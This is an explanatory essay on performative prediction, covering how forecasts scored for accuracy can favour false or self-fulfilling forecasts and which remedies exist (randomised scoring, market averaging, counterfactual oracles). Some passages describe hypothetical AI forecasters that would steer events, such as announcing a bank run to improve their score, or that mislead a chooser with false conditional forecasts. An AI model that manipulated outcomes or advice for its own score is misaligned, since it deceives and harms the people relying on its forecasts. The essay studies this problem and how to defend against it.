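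Holding fixed everything you have heard would be wrong too. Suppose that Santa has put a toy in one of two gifts and coal in the other. One gift is for you and one is for your sister. Before you put a reindeer sticker on one of them, the oracle tells you that the gift you put it on will contain the toy. Santa has already filled the gifts, so putting the sticker on yours won't help you get the toy. But the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a version of causal decision theory that recommends putting it there, because his theory keeps the oracle's statement true in both simulations.

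Gallow disagrees, because a sticker can't move a toy from one package to another. If you had put the sticker on the other gift, the contents would have been the same, and the oracle would probably have told you something else. The oracle's statement depends on your choice even though it comes first, so the simulation should let it vary. To show what goes wrong if it stays fixed, Gallow supposes that your sister values your having the toy at $100. On Hitchcock's theory, she should pay $90 to put the sticker on your gift, even if you can see that the toy is already inside.

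The response rule explains why the sticker seems to matter. Suppose you would put it on your own gift if the oracle said "toy" and on your sister's if it said "coal". If Santa gave you the toy, either statement comes true. If he gave you the coal, "toy" leads you to label the coal and "coal" leads you to label the toy, so a truthful oracle can't say either. If the oracle speaks, you can therefore conclude that you have the toy, but it was in your package before you picked up the sticker.

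## What do forecasters scored for accuracy do when their forecasts change events?

Gallow's oracle tells the truth by stipulation. Other forecasters need a reason to be accurate, so people pay them, or train them if they are machines, according to a score. A common one is squared error. If the forecaster announces a probability p, the loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and a lower loss is better. If the event's true chance is q, the expected loss is

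q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is a penalty for inaccuracy. The second comes from the event's own uncertainty and is largest when the event is as likely to happen as not. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and does best by announcing p = q. A scoring rule is proper if announcing the true chance always scores at least as well as announcing anything else, and strictly proper if it always scores better, as it does with squared error.

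Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

Suppose a website announces the chance p that a concert will sell out, and fans rush to buy tickets when p is high. The true chance after the announcement is q = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the expected loss becomes 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

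| Forecast | True chance after the forecast | Penalty for inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only fixed point is 0.5, and it has the worst score of all. The website gets its best score by announcing that the concert will certainly sell out, or that it certainly won't. Either forecast is wrong by ten percentage points, but it makes the result much easier to predict. The two extremes score equally well, so maximizing the score does not favor a full hall over an empty one.

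### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favor an inaccurate forecast when the forecast affects the outcome. For any such scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a case where that probability is the only fixed point, meaning the only forecast that matches the outcome's probability once the forecast is made, yet another forecast scores better. This can happen even when any change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome's probability.

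They also prove that if we draw a smooth response rule at random from a broad family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range. Under squared error, this is because moving a forecast one percentage point away from a fixed point adds only a tiny penalty for inaccuracy, which depends on the square of the error. But the same move usually changes the event's uncertainty by an amount roughly proportional to the move, so a small step in one direction or the other will improve the expected score.

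For example, if q = 0.36 + 0.4p, the fixed point is 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.24. The best-scoring forecast is 0.8, which makes the true chance 0.68 and the expected loss 0.232. The forecaster therefore overstates the chance by 12 percentage points to reduce the expected loss by only 0.008. If the response rule is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, as in the concert example, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 1.

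Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast of two outcomes is scored by squared error, its error is at most half the slope of the response rule, or 25 percentage points for a slope of 0.5. Their simulations reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. Above that, the largest error shrinks, because the forecast can't go past 0 or 1 and the outcome follows the forecast more closely. They also simulated 948 random response rules with five outcomes. On average, the forecast was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distance. These rules were all linear and invented for the simulations, so the results show that large errors are easy to produce but don't indicate how often they occur in practice.

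When there are several fixed points, the score also affects which outcome the forecaster brings about. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The response rule is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all come true. Under squared error, an honest forecast of 10 per cent has an expected loss of 0.09. But if the system announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to 94.6 per cent and the expected loss falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. The system could have announced a true forecast that left the bank fairly safe, and its score favours a false one that almost certainly ruins it.

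When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a different proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as we like. But any such rule must make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster.

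### Retraining on data that the forecast has changed

Companies usually train a model on recent data, use it, collect new data and train it again, rather than looking directly for the best-scoring forecast. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced a framework called performative prediction for models whose use changes the data. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model.

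When a forecast is a single probability scored by squared error, retraining replaces it with the frequency that followed it, as the town did with its forecasts for the bridge. If the concert website's first forecast is 0, the next ones are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and they approach 0.5. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each time.

Most models have many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and three quantities determine whether retraining settles:

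- ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters;
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of shift in the data;
- γ is a lower limit on how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most this ratio. For the website, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio equals the slope of the response rule, 0.8. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which studies forecasts given as ranges instead of single values, notes that convergence slows as the ratio approaches 1. Halving the distance can take about three rounds at 0.8 and 69 at 0.99. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to settle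 if the ratio is too high or the loss lacks the required shape.

A stable forecast does not always have the lowest loss. For the website, the stable forecast has the worst possible score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a model's loss. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data so that they are easier to fit. Suppose the website announces 0.5 and half its concerts sell out. Switching to a forecast of 1 would raise the loss on the existing data from 0.25 to 0.5. But the switch also changes what fans do, and the loss on the new data is only 0.1. Steering therefore lowers the loss by 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 increase on the existing data.

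The existing data can't reveal this saving, because they show only how fans respond to a forecast of 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. But training a model this way doesn't reward it for steering events, which may be an advantage if steering would mean frightening a bank's depositors.

### When the influence is strong or sudden

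The condition on εβ/γ fails whenever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, which gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a set level. The pupils' actual chance of graduating jumped at that level, so a tiny change in a forecast could greatly change a pupil's prospects, as with a threshold device. Retraining against such a device makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no single model is stable.

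Farina and Perdomo avoid this by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They use no-regret algorithms, learning methods whose average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best single model on the same data. If a forecaster runs such an algorithm for many rounds and then picks one of the resulting models at random for each forecast, the mixture is nearly stable, meaning no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. This holds for any response rule, including those with jumps.

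Forecasts can be stable in this sense and still be wrong. The forecaster that tosses a coin to choose between 49 and 51 per cent has an average loss of 0.2601 against the threshold device. The best single forecast for the same data, 50 per cent, would have had a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is nearly stable even though every forecast is badly wrong.

A no-regret algorithm can require releasing a great many models, but a social media platform may release only a few dozen new models a year, even if it collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that needs far fewer releases. Making the result ten times closer to stable adds a roughly fixed number of releases for each parameter, whereas with the earlier method it multiplied the total. They also prove that if εβ/γ is at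 most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture produces a single stable model.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a single stable model becomes much harder just above 1. In the worst case, it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which an efficient method is unlikely to exist. A stable model may still be easy to find for particular systems.

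Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, identifies one such group. He supposes that the outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a part that is proportional to the forecast, because the platform shows a video more prominently if it expects people to watch it for longer. If s is the first part, the average watch time is s + bf after a forecast of f. When b is 3, plain retraining roughly triples the forecast each round. Hardt adds a penalty, d, for large forecasts, which changes the update to

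next forecast = (s + bf)/(1 + d).

This converges if b is between 0 and 1 + d. With b = 3 and d = 6, the forecast settles at s/4, so it ranks the videos by quality even though the platform's influence is three times as strong as the effect of quality.

The forecasts are far too low. After a forecast of s/4, people watch for s + 3s/4 = 1.75s, which is seven times the forecast. Removing the penalty wouldn't help, because the only forecast that would then come true is −s/2, and watch time can't be negative. Hardt's method is useful when only the ranking matters, but it doesn't make forecasts accurate when they strongly influence watch time. It also needs a large enough penalty, although he shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure b if the model of watch time is correct.

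### Would a system trained for accuracy look for self-fulfilling forecasts?

These results leave open whether a powerful forecasting system would learn to steer events without anyone intending it. *Predictors as Agents* argues that it would. The post describes a system in an AI laboratory that learns to predict what a video camera will show. The staff consult its predictions, so a powerful enough system would learn that its predictions affect what happens. Several different forecasts may then come true if the system made them, and the post argues that it would choose the one with the best score.

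For example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks the system what she will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, and the system would pick the one whose outcome was easier to predict in detail.

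The author later added a note saying the argument was wrong. Suppose the system gives forecast A 70 per cent of the time and forecast B 30 per cent of the time, and each comes true whenever the system gives it. The new data then contain 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. A system trained to match its data will keep those proportions, even if B would score better.

The proportions can still drift if one forecast is less reliable than the other. A commenter on a related post gives an example in which A happens 99 per cent of the time after a forecast of A, and B always happens after a forecast of B. The system learns only how often each outcome occurs, and forecasts each one that often. Each time a forecast of A fails, another B is added to the data, so the system eventually forecasts B almost all the time, although it was not trained to favour the more predictable outcome. But if it gives equal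 weight to all its past data, halving the share of A takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many observations, far more than anyone could collect. If it retrains only on the latest round of data, the share halves in about 69 rounds.

The related post is part of an exchange about a 2019 story by Abram Demski in which a company builds a forecasting machine called Predict-O-Matic. An engineer in the story reasons that the probability of an observation, given that the machine predicts it, amounts to the probability of an event given that same event. This is always 1, so it would seem that the machine could predict anything.

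John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine doesn't have its prediction while it is still computing it. Ordinary learning programs process data about themselves like any other data, with nothing to identify the predictor in the data as the program making the prediction. Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, and looks for a column that would still be true after they read it. A program built only to predict doesn't need to take this extra step.

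Another commenter objected that this depends on how people train the machine. If the training data are fixed in advance, no forecast can affect them. But if the machine makes a forecast and receives a score after the outcome, training could favour versions that find self-fulfilling forecasts. Maxwell answered that the second kind of training sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

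Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that scoring forecasts after the event can lead to either result, depending on how the training procedure calculates its updates. Suppose the concert website announces 0.6, which makes the true chance 0.58.

- The usual update treats the outcome as given and asks which forecast would have fitted it better. On average it lowers the forecast from 0.6 towards 0.58, and repeated updates lead to the fixed point at 0.5.
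- A second kind of update compares the scores that follow different forecasts. It finds that slightly higher forecasts score better, because they make the concert more certain to sell out, so it raises the forecast and ends at 1.

Many reinforcement learning methods use updates of the second kind. Treutlein and Hudson, citing Krueger and colleagues (2020), point out that such updates can also enter a system unnoticed. If engineers try several training procedures and keep the one whose models have the lowest total loss, they may select a procedure that produces steering, even though every update is of the first kind.

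Maxwell later argued, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, that a machine with no concept of itself can still reach fixed points. The simplest way is for people to ask it the same question repeatedly, with its last answer and people's reactions included in its data. Each answer then takes account of the one before, so the website's forecasts would move from 0 towards 0.5, as they do under retraining. Two machines that each read the other's forecasts could also reach a fixed point together.

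The machine could also search for a fixed point within a single forecast. It would do so if it assumed only that some other predictor is always right, and revised its account of the future until that predictor's forecast matched what follows it. Maxwell adds that a machine that simulates itself simulating itself might also search for one. If the innermost simulation crashes, the next one out predicts what follows the crash, the one outside that predicts what follows that prediction, and so on. Each layer applies the response rule once more.

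These routes are not equally dangerous. Repeated use moves the website's forecast to 0.5, its worst-scoring forecast, so the process makes forecasts consistent with their effects without steering towards outcomes that are easy to predict. The forecasts may also never settle, as with the rule R(p) = 1 − p. Where there are several fixed points, the starting forecast usually determines which one the machine reaches. That is less worrying than a machine that chooses among them to improve its own score, but a bank could still fail because the first forecast happened to be too high.

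People's reactions can also help make forecasts come true. In the discussion under Maxwell's post, Demski imagines someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and then does it if they can. Their behaviour becomes more regular, so the machine's forecasts become more accurate. Together they settle on the forecasts that work best as suggestions, though neither was aiming to make the forecasts self-fulfilling.

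The claims in this dispute have very different levels of support. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that accuracy scores can reward forecasts that influence outcomes, and simulated the size of the errors. Other proofs show where particular updates lead if the response rule meets certain conditions. The Wisconsin schools provide real-world evidence that forecasts can change outcomes abruptly, but not that the forecasting model exploited this. *Predictors as Agents* and Maxwell's posts are thought experiments, and their claims about how a powerful system would represent itself are conjecture.

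In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) want to use language models as pure predictors. They explicitly assume that such a model is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and doesn't choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. They think this is easier to achieve than other training goals because prediction is a simple goal. Myopia alone wouldn't stop the concert website from steering, though, since each of its forecasts affects the event it predicts. The model would also have to treat that event as unaffected by the forecast when choosing what to forecast.

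### Advising someone who is choosing

A forecaster can also affect events by giving conditional forecasts to someone who uses them to make a decision. Suppose a town will hire one of two contractors, and a consultant forecasts each one's chance of finishing on time if hired. The town hires the contractor with the higher forecast and later scores that forecast by squared error. It can't score the other forecast, because nobody will find out how the other contractor would have done.

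The consultant knows that contractor A has a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and contractor B only a 10 per cent chance. If the consultant is honest, the town hires A and the consultant's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the consultant says 5 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, the town hires B and the expected loss is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecast for B is accurate, and nobody checks the false forecast for A. Lying therefore improves the consultant's expected score, but it leaves the town with a 90 per cent chance that its project will be late.

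Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a proper scoring rule can reward false advice in this way. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, Chen and others proposed in 2014 that the chooser could correct the incentive by randomising, which must give every option some chance of being chosen, however bad its forecast. Randomising isn't enough by itself, as the table shows for a town that hires the contractor with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other contractor 10 per cent of the time.

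| How the town hires and scores | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss if the consultant gives A 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Hires the higher forecast 90% of the time | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| The same, but divides the loss by the chance of that hire | 0.33 | 0.63 |

In the last row, a loss counts ten times as much if the town hired the contractor who had a 10 per cent chance of getting the job, which exactly offsets how rarely that happens. Each forecast therefore adds its own expected loss to the total, whichever contractor the town favours. The consultant gains nothing by changing the town's choice, and does best by forecasting honestly for both contractors.

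The same method works in a decision market, where traders bet on what would follow from each option and the chooser acts on the prices. But the chooser has to be willing to take the worse option sometimes, which in the town's case lowers the chance of finishing the project on time from 60 to 55 per cent. If the town hires the worse contractor only 1 per cent of the time, it gives up half a percentage point, but any loss the consultant takes when that happens is multiplied by 100, so bad luck can ruin a good consultant. And nobody should accept even a small chance of an option like leaving a dangerous dam unrepaired just to keep an adviser honest.

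Another solution is to give the adviser a share in the chooser's success. Oesterheld and colleagues cite work showing that, if the chooser always takes the best-looking option, the score has to agree in some sense with the chooser's own goals. For example, the town could award the consultant 2p − p² points if the hired contractor finishes on time and −p² points otherwise, where p is the forecast for that contractor. If the true chance is q, the expected award is

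2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

This is highest when the forecast is accurate and q is as large as possible. Honest advice that leads the town to hire A is worth 0.36 points, compared with 0.01 for B, so the consultant now wants the town to hire the better contractor. The town doesn't have to randomise, but it learns less about the rejected contractor, because the consultant could give B any forecast below 60 per cent and the town would still hire A. The town also has to know what it wants and put that into the score, although it hired a neutral forecaster to keep its goals separate from the forecast.

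Markets can weaken a forecaster's influence without changing the scoring rule. Treutlein and Hudson consider a simple prediction market whose public forecast is an average of many traders' forecasts. If each trader has little weight, none can steer the event much, so each does best by forecasting accurately. The public forecast then ends up close to a fixed point. This protection fails if a few traders have most of the weight or if traders cooperate.

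### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to influence events by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. After the oracle writes an answer, a random device determines whether people will see it. Usually they do, and the oracle receives no score. Occasionally the device erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle is scored on how well the answer matches what then happens. The oracle can't tell in advance which will occur, so it does best by always forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

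Suppose the concert has a 30 per cent chance of selling out when the website publishes no forecast. Fans never see the forecasts that are scored, so the oracle can no longer improve its score by forecasting 0 or 1. It forecasts 0.3, which is accurate if the forecast stays unpublished. If the website publishes it, the chance of selling out becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34, so the forecast is four percentage points too low.

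People often need a warning to tell them what would happen if it were not given. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh and was surprised when its people repented and the city survived. Judged by what happened, the prophecy was wrong. Levmore also describes the economist Alex Tabarrok's concern that the likely response to a warning can discourage politicians from giving it. A counterfactual score would judge Jonah by what would have happened to Nineveh if its people had never heard him, and the Los Angeles officials by what the weekend traffic would have been if they had said nothing.

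Scoring a disaster forecast this way, though, requires withholding the warning and letting the disaster happen. A city can't erase one flood warning in a hundred just to score its forecaster. The oracle is better suited to frequent, low-stakes questions, though it still learns slowly. If the device erases 1 per cent of the answers, 10,000 questions produce only about 100 scores. The erasure also has to be random. If answers went unread only when the office was on fire, the oracle would learn to forecast what happens during fires, rather than what would happen on an ordinary day if nobody read its answer.

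The oracle's published answers aren't scored, so it can't usefully answer questions about the effects of its own answers. For example, it can't be scored on whether a plan it supplies will work, because people have to read the plan to follow it. For the same reason, it can't be asked for a forecast that will still be right after publication, and its score neither rewards nor penalises it for manipulating its readers. It also can't be scored on questions that nobody can ever check, such as whether a proposed law would have prevented a past war.

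Maxwell suggests a similar remedy that changes the question instead of the score. People could ask a machine what would happen if they ignored its forecast and took no action, and then what would happen if they took a particular action. He adds that the question may have to specify that people ignore every other powerful predictor. Otherwise one machine could forecast the effects of another's published answer, and the two could still work towards a fixed point together. Relying on unread answers has the same weakness if a second oracle publishes its answer to the same question.

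Asking about a particular action brings back the consultant's problem, since people can check only what follows the action they take. In principle, they could combine the two remedies by having the device pick the action at random whenever it erased an answer, and scoring the oracle on its forecast for that action. A scored forecast could then not affect the choice of action or its outcome, but people would have to carry out randomly chosen actions without reading the advice they had asked for.
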